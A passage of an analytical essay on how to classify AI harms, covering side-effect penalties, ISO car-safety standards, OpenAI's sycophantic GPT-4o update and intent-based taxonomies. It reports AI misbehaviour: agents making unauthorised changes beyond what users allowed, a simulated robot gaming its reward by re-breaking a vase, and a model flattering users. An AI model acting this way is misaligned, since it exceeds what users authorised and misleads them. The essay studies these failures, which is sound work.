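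The unintentional class puts broken systems together with working ones. The AI Incident Database, which uses software to apply MIT's labels to its incidents, labels both of the following entries "Unintentional". The ShotSpotter entry is about a system that allegedly did its job badly, while *Amazon’s Search and Recommendation Algorithms Found by Auditors to Have Boosted Products* is about a side effect of ordinary ranking. The database's guide to these labels, *MIT*, equates unintentional risks with "unintended consequences", but its example is a system that develops biases because its training data were incomplete. Anyone looking for the incidents that better testing might have prevented would have to reread them all.

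MIT's definition also treats "unintended" as if it meant "unexpected", the confusion de Zwart complained about. A dentist expects drilling to cause pain, so the pain is intentional under this definition. The same confusion may explain why the software marked the harm in the AI Incident Database's *Kronos Scheduling Algorithm Allegedly Caused Financial Issues for Starbucks Employees* as "Intentional", whereas Hoffmann classes it as unintentional. If Starbucks expected erratic shifts but did not want them, each label is correct by its own definition.

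Slattery and colleagues were organising risks as other writers had presented them. A coarse division may be good enough for that, but it is much less useful for choosing a remedy.

### Careless deployment under a kinder name

Somebody chose the setting for each system, and could often have foreseen the results. A schedule that tracks customer numbers is bound to change when those numbers do. TechTarget's *Kronos shift scheduling software a grind for Starbucks worker* (2015) describes a barista in Atlanta whose manager blamed the software for her erratic hours. The category "mismatched context" risks giving the company the same excuse, because it attributes the harm to the setting and can sound as though nobody was responsible.

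Amazon is open to a similar charge. Juneja and Mitra wrote that it had taken no steps against vaccine misinformation. Evidently it could act against harmful products when it chose to, since it had already removed a million fake products after press reports about bogus coronavirus treatments.

Hoffmann accepts much of this, criticising Starbucks for ignoring its workers' needs and conceding that the line between integration harm and harm by design is hard to draw because intent is a spectrum. It is especially hard for outsiders, who rarely know how a company reached its decisions. Two Amazon cases, for example, both involve search rankings that hurt somebody and differ only in the company's purpose. Hoffmann classifies the vaccine results as integration harm, and allegations that Amazon India rigged its search engine to favour its own brands as harm by design.

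Defenders of the category can reply that carelessness is still different from intent. A driver who hits a cyclist while checking a phone is to blame but did not mean to do it, and preventing such crashes takes different measures from preventing deliberate attacks. This defends the word "unintentional" well, but "mismatched context" less well. ShotSpotter fits the latter phrase, because the same system would probably have caused shorter delays in a city with more officers to spare. However, Amazon's search engine was used in the shop it was built for, and the Kronos software did what Kronos sold it to do. Hoffmann traces the Starbucks case to "one-sided consideration of stakeholders' needs in algorithmic design", which suggests that what the software optimised mattered at least as much as where Starbucks used it.

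## The view that a bad specification is itself a failure

The second view is that a system with a bad specification is defective even if it follows the specification perfectly. If an architect designs a bridge without accounting for the weight of lorries, a builder who follows the drawings exactly still produces a bad bridge. The defect is in the drawings, since the builder made no mistake. By the same reasoning, the health score failed because its makers chose the wrong thing to predict, and the remedy is to correct the specification.

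### Hazards without faults

Car safety engineers already divide hazards along this line, using two standards from ISO, the international standards organization. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO 26262, 2018) covers hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The malfunction might be a random hardware failure or a systematic failure, such as a programming error that affects every car of the same model.

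ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards in systems that have not malfunctioned. It defines the safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can lie in the specification of the whole vehicle or of one of its electronic parts, or in how such a part performs. The standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, but it covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention while the car helps with the steering.

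*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. It should switch on only in suitable conditions, such as on a divided highway with clear lane markings. The car's perception software judges whether the conditions are right. If it judges wrongly, even with nothing in the car broken, the feature may switch on where the driver still needs to steer, and the driver may let go.

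Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, analysed this hazard both ways. In the analysis for faults, they gave it the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures, because the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they found that it could cause severe injuries, although drivers could normally control it, and that the risk therefore needed further assessment. They recommend that the car confirm its location with several kinds of sensing before the feature switches on. Their example does not describe an actual crash.

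The perception software in that example performs badly. The health score is more like an insufficiency of specification. Suppose the software is accurate, but the specification allows hands-off driving on any road with clear lane markings. The feature would then switch on, as specified, on a well-marked mountain road with bends too tight for it to handle. More accurate perception would not help, because the software already detects the markings correctly.

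### Where an accurate but harmful system belongs

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that many AI products do not work, and that even critics too often assume they do. They started with a public spreadsheet of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, picked out 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them by cause.

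| Group | Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring criminality from a person's face |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime without accurate data on where it happens |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice software that flagged 97% of recordings from an English test |
| | Implementation | An Idaho benefits formula that relied on corrupt data |
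| | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave |
| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness | A search engine that gave advice on what not to do in a seizure as advice on what to do |
| | Adversarial attack | Masks that fool facial recognition |
| | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police searching for suspects with unsuitable photographs |
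| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Facial recognition marketed to police at too low a confidence setting |

The health score predicted cost well, but it still fits Raji and colleagues' category of design failure. That category covers models whose design specifications are "inappropriate for the task", and the choice of target variable is one of the decisions they say can make them so. Their introduction also includes a hospital algorithm that put healthy patients ahead of sick ones in a list of products that do not work. This appears to be the same score.

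The health score could also count as practically impossible, a label Raji and colleagues apply when developers have no data that could measure their goal, so any proxy they choose will be inappropriate. The right label depends on whether the score's makers could have found a better measure of medical need. If so, they made a design error and should correct it, but if no such measure existed, they should not have built the score.

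Raji and colleagues use "unanticipated interactions" for harms that arise when a system is used in ways its designers had not planned for. In one year, for example, Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which made false matches more likely. The designers had not planned for such pictures. The health score does not fit this category because it caused harm in the use its makers had planned.

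The slower police response in Chicago is harder to classify because Raji and colleagues concentrated on the technology itself and set aside failures of the surrounding infrastructure or environment. If a perfectly accurate gunshot detector still takes officers away from other calls, their taxonomy has no obvious label for the result. Integration harm describes that case better than design failure, which is the better label for the health score.

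Two taxonomies can classify the same case differently. Hoffmann blames human oversight for the accusations of cheating on the English test. Raji and colleagues instead blame the design, which seems to have put catching cheats ahead of protecting honest candidates, though they concede that outsiders can't be sure how the developers trained the model. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against the resulting immigration decisions, 3,600 won.

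Raji and colleagues care about the word "failure" because a product that does not work should not be on sale, whereas people have to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms. Failure also makes legal action possible. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive anyone. A company that sold a cost predictor as a way to find the sickest patients might face such a case. If it had sold the same software as a cost predictor, the claim would have been true, and a buyer looking for the sickest patients would have chosen the wrong tool.

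### Accidents from a wrong objective

AI safety researchers have reached a similar view. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists a wrong objective as one of the main sources of accidents. Pursuing such an objective might cause harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so a system can have an accident, in the paper's sense, without making any error.

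Designers can get an objective wrong by leaving things out. For example, a robot might smash a vase because its objective has no term for vases. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such possibility in advance.

Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising change to the environment in general. They reasoned that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the idea as a formula:

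total reward = r − β · d(s, b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the present state of the world, and b is the baseline state to compare it with. The function d measures the distance between s and b, and β sets how much that distance counts.

Suppose the robot earns 10 for taking the direct route and 9 for a slower route around the vase, and breaking the vase adds 1 to the distance. If β is 2, the direct route is worth 8, so the robot goes around. If β is 0.5, the direct route is worth 9.5, so the robot breaks the vase. But a very high β can keep the robot from doing its task at all. If it earns 10 for making an omelette, and breaking the eggs also adds 1 to the distance, a β of 20 makes the omelette worth −10, so the robot does better by staying still.

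### The choice of baseline

The obvious baseline, the world as it was when the robot started, gives the robot a reason to prevent even changes that have nothing to do with it. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The robot only has to reach a certain square, and can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting state as baseline, it took the dish off the belt so that the customer could not eat it.

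Comparing the world with how it would be if the robot had never acted solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats the dish in that case too, but it creates another problem. In a second simulation, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The robot therefore rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks.

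Krakovna and colleagues preferred to compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing in just its last step. The robot is then penalized once for each change, at the time it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that will break two steps after the robot puts it on a belt, the method also has to predict how both situations would develop.

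This baseline also has drawbacks, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Suppose a robot on its way to the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The step-by-step method penalizes the robot for the broken vase as soon as the door opens. Closing the door does not reduce the penalty, so the penalty gives the robot no incentive to close it. People want the robot to undo some of its effects and not others, and Lindner and colleagues concluded that no existing baseline could distinguish between the two.

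Doing nothing may also be dangerous. A car that stops steering on a highway will probably crash, so comparing its behavior with inaction treats a crash as normal. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default for such systems, but doing so takes a lot of work and is not always possible.

### What later work found

The measure of distance raises similar difficulties. One early measure depended only on whether the robot could still get back to the baseline, so breaking one vase received the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with the average loss in the robot's ability to reach each possible state. This accounts for the size of an effect but not whether the effect is good or bad. Amodei and colleagues had already observed that a side effect everyone likes doesn't need to be avoided.

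In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested a related penalty in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Players earn points for adding or removing cells of certain colours on a grid. Green patterns also grow on the grid but do not affect the score. Turner and colleagues penalised their agent for changing its ability to achieve one extra goal, which they had not chosen with the green patterns in mind.

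The penalty reduced damage to the patterns in all four tasks, by about 25% to 72% compared with an agent trained the same way without it. The penalised agent scored at least as well as the unpenalised one in three tasks and worse in the fourth. When the researchers raised the weight on the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

More recent work tends to move away from a single penalty fixed in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* recommends updating the objective continually as the system interacts with its designer and its surroundings, or limiting what the system can do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have studied side effects in language-model agents mostly in evaluation and much less in training. It also reports training agents with examples of what not to do, but none of these agents learned to ask which contact the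 user meant when a request was ambiguous.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does not use a baseline. Its 201 test tasks involve simulated email, calendars and support tickets, and each comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. A program checks the agent's changes against this list. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage should not also comment on the linked internal ticket.

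Across 11 models, agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included such a change. Ambiguous requests inflate the 12.8% figure, because the test automatically counts their goal as met and treats any action before asking for clarification as unauthorised. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs went beyond what the user had authorised. The test does not measure whether these changes would have hurt anyone.

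GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal almost equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but their rates of unauthorised changes were 7.5% and 23.9%. Someone who checked only whether the work was done would have missed this difference.

Some of these failures are malfunctions in the strict sense. The researchers had instructed every model to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the models acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs. The needless comment on a ticket is more like the broken vase, because the user never mentioned the ticket.

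These results also weaken a 2022 argument by Raji and colleagues, who called fears of AI systems pursuing misspecified objectives extremely premature because those fears presuppose systems that can carry out a clearly stated objective. Such systems now exist, at least for routine office work.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. The company published two accounts of the episode, which describe what it had rewarded, what it had tested and what it had wanted.

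OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making the high-scoring kind more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

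Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version of GPT-4o generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, mainly because of its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company decided to launch despite the testers' unease because the other results were favourable.

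The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and neither account estimates how many of them came to harm.

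As far as outsiders can tell, the update did well on its training signal. OpenAI published no reward scores, but training pushed the model towards high-scoring responses, and trial users approved of the result. In practice, the specification was something like pleasing the user in the moment.

The update also broke rules that OpenAI had already written. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, included a section headed "Don't be sycophantic" in its 11 April version, two weeks before the rollout finished. The section says the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku. An answer that only praises the poem counts as a violation, while the approved answer praises it and suggests how to improve it.

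Whether the update malfunctioned depends on which part of the design specification it is compared with. The specification includes both written rules and training signals, and the update departed from the rules while doing what the signals rewarded. It clearly missed the ideal specification, meaning the behavior OpenAI wanted. Outsiders usually have to infer a company's intentions, but OpenAI had published its own beforehand, and it later withdrew the model even though its own trial users liked it.

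People described the episode as both a side effect and a malfunction. OpenAI wrote that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects". The software engineer Willison (2025) compared the company's longer account to a good report on a service outage and called the problem an "AI personality bug". OpenAI proposed the kind of repairs that a specification failure calls for. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before each launch and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. A better reward signal might have prevented the episode, but listening to the testers would have prevented it too.

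### Whether "failure" still excludes anything

One objection to this view is that it makes "malfunction" meaningless. If every outcome people regret proves that the specification was bad, then every harmful system has malfunctioned by definition.

ISO 21448 deals with a version of this problem, which it calls functional insufficiencies. ISO accepts that these could be interpreted as systematic faults, which ISO 26262 already covers, but keeps them separate because they need different measures. Under ISO 26262, engineers assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it. An engineer who followed only that standard could verify every part of the hands-off feature without asking whether it should switch on for mountain roads. To find out, engineers have to test the car in many different situations and keep monitoring it after sale. "Malfunction" can therefore keep its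 strict meaning, and "specification failure" can name this other kind of defect.

"Specification failure" could still expand to cover everything people regret. Raji and colleagues saw this risk when defining a working product, and rejected "meeting stakeholder expectations" because it would bring in every ethical complaint about AI. To be useful, the term "specification failure" needs a standard that does not depend on how people feel about the outcome afterwards. OpenAI's published rules provide one for the GPT-4o update. In car safety, the standard is unreasonable risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list several tests of what is reasonable, such as whether the automated function is at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. A car that passes may still crash occasionally even if its specification was not at fault.

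The view is harder to apply when makers got what they wanted. The simulated pricing programs that kept prices high earned more for their owners, and Starbucks wanted lower labour costs. By those aims, neither specification failed, although customers paid more and baristas lost sleep. Car safety avoids this difficulty because a risk can be unreasonable even if the manufacturer accepts it. Applying the same approach to shift schedules or social media feeds would require someone other than the company to decide how much disruption to workers' lives, or how much outrage, is unreasonable.

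## The view that the harm is a design choice

Starbucks got the lower labour costs it wanted, and its baristas bore the disruption. On the third view, somebody chose a design that led to this harm, could have chosen another, and should be held responsible for the harm.

### Effects outside the designer's remit

Parvin and Pollock make the case through a coffee-shop conversation, a composite of several they took part in. An enthusiast for smart cities describes a central control system that clears traffic for ambulances. A feminist scholar objects that it would allow mass surveillance, that one hack could spread across the whole city, and that patients who reach the hospital sooner may still wait a long time there. "There are always unintended consequences," he replies, and considers the matter closed. When she persists, he says these issues are for policymakers and that hospitals have a separate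 budget.

Parvin and Pollock think people now often use "unintended consequences" for effects they can anticipate but regard as somebody else's job to deal with. They call this the "angel trick", after the "god trick", Donna Haraway's name for claiming to see everything from nowhere. Someone using the angel trick claims authority over one small domain and claims to be powerless over the rest, which can look like modesty.

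Their argument has four premises:

1. Designers and their sponsors could have anticipated many of the harms that people call unintended consequences.
2. They leave those harms out by defining the project narrowly, which is itself a decision.
3. People who go ahead with something that has a knowable potential for harm are accountable for that harm.
4. The word "unintended" wrongly suggests that nobody saw the harm coming.

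It follows that the phrase excuses people who ought to answer for a choice.

The argument depends mainly on its first premise, that someone could have anticipated the harm. Parvin and Pollock rely on it because they concede that outsiders cannot know what decision-makers intended. The premise holds for the police delays in Chicago, which the city could have estimated, but it is weaker for Amazon's vaccine results, which were harder to predict. The coffee-shop conversation cannot show how often the premise holds, because Parvin and Pollock wrote both sides of it.

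*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) provides some better evidence, from interviews with 20 computer science researchers at North American universities. All 20 thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but none did so proactively. Some left the matter to their university's ethics board, although US rules bar those boards from reviewing a study's wider effects on society. Junior researchers often relied on their advisers. These findings support the second premise, though here the narrow remit looks more like habit than a deliberate decision.

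The interviews are less clear about whether the researchers could have foreseen the harm. One researcher changed topics after Reddit users watched a video of a project and raised a problem the researcher had not thought of. The researcher could probably have found it earlier by asking a few outsiders, since strangers spotted it from a video. Another, who worked on language processing, said it was "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before seeing a system in real use. That researcher had expected little interest in a prototype, but the public sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it fail. Only nine of the 20 researchers had released a public product, so the interviews are weak evidence about large companies.

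### Five questions about the creators

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classify harms by who was accountable and what they expected. They consider only harm to society as a whole, including harm to individuals if it is widespread enough. They ask up to five questions, stopping at the first "no".

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Critch and Russell's example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | In 2010, trading programs from many firms briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market |
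| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. "Bigger than expected" | A free advice chatbot spreads to half of young adults, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. "Worse than expected" | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable strategy despite its employees' warnings |
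| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Criminals adapt delivery drones to carry explosives |

If the answer to the last question is yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponization. Apart from the stock market crash, the examples are hypothetical.

The first question separates the simulated pricing programs from the feed. Together, rival firms' programs kept prices high, so the harm would be Type 1. A single company builds a social media feed and usually expects it to have a large effect on society. If the company did not set out to hurt anyone, the answer to the third question determines whether the harm is "worse than expected" or "willful indifference".

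In the email story, an assistant drafts replies and privately explains each one to the user. It learns from which drafts users send. Users send more drafts when the explanations make them nervous about giving offence, so the assistant learns to make them nervous. Years pass before anyone notices the pattern, and the creators then wish they had asked users how they felt about their email.

In the story about willful indifference, a company's automated testing finds that the company gains users when users cause one another problems that only its tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, which finds no fault because nobody can interpret the testing system. Both systems learned their harmful behaviour without anyone asking for it, but only people in the second company had objected.

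### How the same feed changes class

Suppose a company launches a feed in January that ranks posts by predicted engagement, and expects it to benefit people. By spring the feed is spreading outrage, so the harm counts as "worse than expected". In June the company's researchers report that the ranking is causing serious damage. The managers believe the report but change nothing. From then on the harm counts as "willful indifference", even though the code hasn't changed. Anyone classifying the harm therefore needs to know when it happened and what the company knew at the time.

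It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. The researchers may know in June and the chief executive only in September. *Operational Agency* (2026) quotes a 1987 American ruling that treats the combined knowledge of a corporation's separate parts as the corporation's own. Under that rule the company knew in June, but if only people with the power to change the ranking count, it knew in September.

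Critch and Russell's third question also favours companies that avoid learning about harm, because a company that never studies its feed can stay in the "worse than expected" category indefinitely. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, call such harms "willfully unforeseen" when a thorough analysis would have identified them but the organisation had reasons not to carry one out. They hold people responsible for harms those people should have foreseen as well as for harms they did foresee. Critch and Russell propose that companies with many users keep account of those users' well-being, which would make it harder for the companies to remain ignorant.

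The name "willful indifference" can also be unfair. The managers might start building a safer ranking as soon as they read the June report, but leave the old one running for two months while they test the new one. They expect a substantial risk and do not intend harm, so they would fall into the same class as managers who suppress the report. None of the five questions concerns what the creators did about the risk.

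### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

A stronger claim is that the creators' expectations are irrelevant. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics (the study of how complex systems regulate themselves), coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does". Quality Digest quotes his advice from *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system from its actions". One of Beer's deliberately absurd examples was the train near his home in Wales. It was noisy and had no smoking carriage, so he concluded that its purpose was to stop him working or smoking on the journey. Another passenger could have concluded that the same train had a different purpose.

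Used this way, the slogan is advice to look at what a system does before believing what its owners claim. It resembles the idea of a revealed specification and is just as ambiguous.

Other people use the slogan to make claims about design or motive. The technologist Anil Dash writes in *Systems* (2024) that "the machine is never broken", and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce. That may be a useful starting point, but if it were true without exception, no system could ever malfunction. The Arkansas software that miscalculated disabled people's care hours, for example, would have to count as designed to miscalculate them.

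In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the slogan was obviously false. A hospital that cures two-thirds of its cancer patients does not exist to cure only two-thirds of them; it is attempting something difficult. New York's buses do not exist to emit carbon dioxide, which is a side effect of running them.

Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the initials of the slogan), judges a supposed purpose by how well it predicts behaviour. The hospital would eventually accept a cheap and easy way to cure more patients. If its cure rate were heading for 70%, it would fire anyone who proposed bringing the rate back down to 66%. "Cure as many as possible" predicts both reactions, and "cure 66%" predicts neither. Alexander also objects that people who use the slogan tend to pick whichever effect they like least. A feed spreads outrage, wedding photographs and shoe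 advertisements, and the slogan gives no reason to call any one of them its purpose.

Aashish Reddy defended a narrower version in *Come On Scott Alexander*, arguing that goals belong to people and purposes to systems. The slogan works best where an institution's own structure produces the outcome, so that changing the structure would change the result. A civil service that rewards caution will be slow even if its leaders want rapid change, whereas a cancer hospital fails to cure some patients because the disease is hard to treat. A feed is more like the civil service, because the company sets the ranking rule and can replace it. But this shows only that a result might be avoidable, not that it is the system's purpose. Exhaust fumes are not the purpose of New York's diesel buses, even though the city could switch to electric ones.

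*The Purpose of a System is what it Rewards* (robotelvis, 2025) proposes a different amendment. Under its rule, the purpose of a feed that ranks posts by engagement is engagement, and outrage is a side effect unless the company rewards it directly.

One of Alexander's commenters, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested a more useful test, taken from the Catholic principle of double effect, which sets out when people may do good in a way they know will also cause harm. The test is whether the system would give up the harm if it could keep the good. A company would presumably accept a feed that held people's attention equally well with less outrage, so outrage is probably not its aim. Whether it would accept 2% less engagement in exchange for less outrage is a separate question, and the answer would show how much harm it tolerates for profit. Alexander found the test interesting but pointed out that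 people within an organisation may give different answers. For example, a charity's donors might be glad to stop paying its chief executive, but the chief executive would not want that.

Researchers who classify incidents can avoid the dispute by adopting the opposite rule. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, defines a system's purpose in its coding instructions by how the provider presents the system. Harm from a system's design still counts as harm "within purpose" if people were using the system for its evident purpose. Coders can therefore record that the design caused harm without deciding whether anyone wanted that harm.

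Beer himself assigned blame without assuming hidden motives. *The Culpabliss Error* (Beer, 1997) introduced the word "culpabliss" for "culpable ignorance of consequence". One of its examples was Beer's own diabetes medicine, which the manufacturer sealed in foil-backed packs, one pill at a time, to improve hygiene. Diabetes often damages the nerves in the fingers, so Beer frequently dropped the pill and took it off the floor. The manufacturer presumably did not want this, but could have predicted it by thinking about who takes the medicine. Beer suggested that newspapers run a weekly column of such cases called "They should have known".

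### What the replies leave standing

The most direct reply is that foreseeing a harm is different from aiming at it. This defeats the claim that outrage must be a feed's purpose, but it does not clear the makers of responsibility. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) compares developers to someone who throws a rock at another person's head and refuses to recognise what will probably happen. It argues that developers bear some responsibility for uses they could reasonably foresee, even unwanted ones, although taking steps to make those uses less likely may absolve them. Critch and Russell's scheme leaves out what the makers did about the risk. The paper is about civilian AI that other people adapt for military use. The makers of a feed are closer to the harm, because their own ranking determines which posts appear.

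Defenders of a design can also point out that every design has known drawbacks. Bliss and colleagues note that self-driving cars could use less energy per mile and still raise total emissions if people travel further. If knowingly accepting a drawback were always wrong, nobody could run a bus service. But defenders who argue this way concede that the makers knew about the drawback and accepted it, which is most of what "design choice" means. The two sides can still disagree about whether the benefits were worth it, who was harmed, and whether a less harmful design was available.

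Developers who argue that the benefits of AI agents dwarf even large-scale risks need to be able to predict harms as well as benefits. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes this argument and warns against presuming that developers can forecast the good outcomes accurately but cannot predict the bad ones. Parvin and Pollock notice a similar asymmetry in how readily designers claim credit for good consequences.

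Hindsight is a more serious problem for Parvin and Pollock's first premise. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and critics usually describe a harm as foreseeable after it has happened. Bliss and colleagues, for example, describe biased hiring software and the social effects of social media as foreseeable after the fact.

According to *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, does not hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen. They can be liable without having foreseen the exact chain of events. In a 1949 case from Mississippi, a worker was cleaning a machine with petrol near an open flame when a rat ran out, caught fire and ran back inside, causing an explosion. The employer was liable because the risk of fire was foreseeable, even if the rat's part in it was not. By analogy,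 a social media company could be liable without having foreseen which posts would spread, if it could have foreseen that rewarding reactions might favour posts that provoke them.

A company cannot argue that a risk was clear only in hindsight if somebody had already put it in writing, so this argument does not excuse what the managers in the feed example did after June. The argument matters most when a company did no analysis and a critic has to imagine what one would have found. A partial safeguard against hindsight bias is to show the original design to people who do not know what happened and ask them what might go wrong.

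## The view that harms should not be sorted by intent

Classifying a harm as misuse, an accident or willful indifference requires knowing what the people involved wanted or expected, which outsiders, such as the coders behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, often cannot find out. The fourth view sorts harms in other ways. Its structural form is based on the incentives and circumstances around a system, while other versions, common among regulators, sort by the resulting harm or by where it arises.

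### Incentives and context

Discussions of AI risk often divide it into misuse by bad actors and accidents in which a system misbehaves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. Policymakers then try to deter bad actors or make engineers more careful, although the causes often arise much earlier.

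The main illustration of this view is the European railways of 1914. On one prominent account of how the First World War began, railway timetables were so tightly linked that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a wider war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example clarifies the idea but does not prove it.

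Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI could undermine nuclear deterrence even if it worked perfectly and played no part in the fighting. Deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to track, a country might fear losing its weapons and escalate early in a crisis.

To tell when structure matters, they ask whether a change in one person's or organisation's behaviour would have made the harm much less likely. If not, it may be more useful to ask what made the situation so dangerous. They compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche.

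Their other example fits this test less well. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and early commentary blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. Those incentives help to explain the decision. Better vision software would not have changed it, but leaving the brake on would have prevented this crash.

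*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that a category for risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries and overlap with misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted the structural perspective to complement the misuse and accident perspectives. Their argument is a good reason to ask about incentives, but not to stop asking about intent.

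### Where an engagement feed would go

Shah and colleagues cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for their category of structural risk, but they still use intent in their scheme. They group risks that call for similar remedies into four areas (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks), and they separate these areas partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. The structural category covers harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough for people to counteract them.

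Applying their definitions to a feed that spreads outrage gives different answers depending on the company and its competitors.

| Area | What it covers | Would the feed fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user makes the system do harm, against the developer's intent | Only where users deliberately exploit the ranking |
| Misalignment | The system "knowingly" does harm that the developer did not intend | Yes, if the company would reject what its ranking rewards |
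| Mistakes | A short series of outputs does harm that the system did not know about | Probably not, because the harm builds up over months |
| Structural risks | Changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented the harm | Only if other platforms would have kept the harm going |

"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. A system causes harm knowingly if the reason for the harm lies in the model or its training and the designers would not endorse it. A badly chosen training target counts as such a reason, so the health score would probably be a case of misalignment. But a chatbot that jokes about death when it has not been told that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, because the reason lies outside the system.

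A company that knows about the outrage and accepts it for the sake of engagement is harder to classify. The feed is not going against the company's wishes, so misalignment fits poorly. Whether the risk is structural depends on what users would do if the company changed its ranking. Suppose three platforms each show outrage-heavy feeds to 100 million people, and one of them switches to a calmer ranking. The number of people seeing such feeds falls from 300 million to 210 million if 10 million of its users leave for the other two, but only to 290 million if 90 million leave. The company could have prevented much of the harm by itself in the first case, but very little in the second. If users would stay, a company that knowingly keeps its old ranking may fit none of the four areas. Shah and colleagues do not claim that their areas cover everything.

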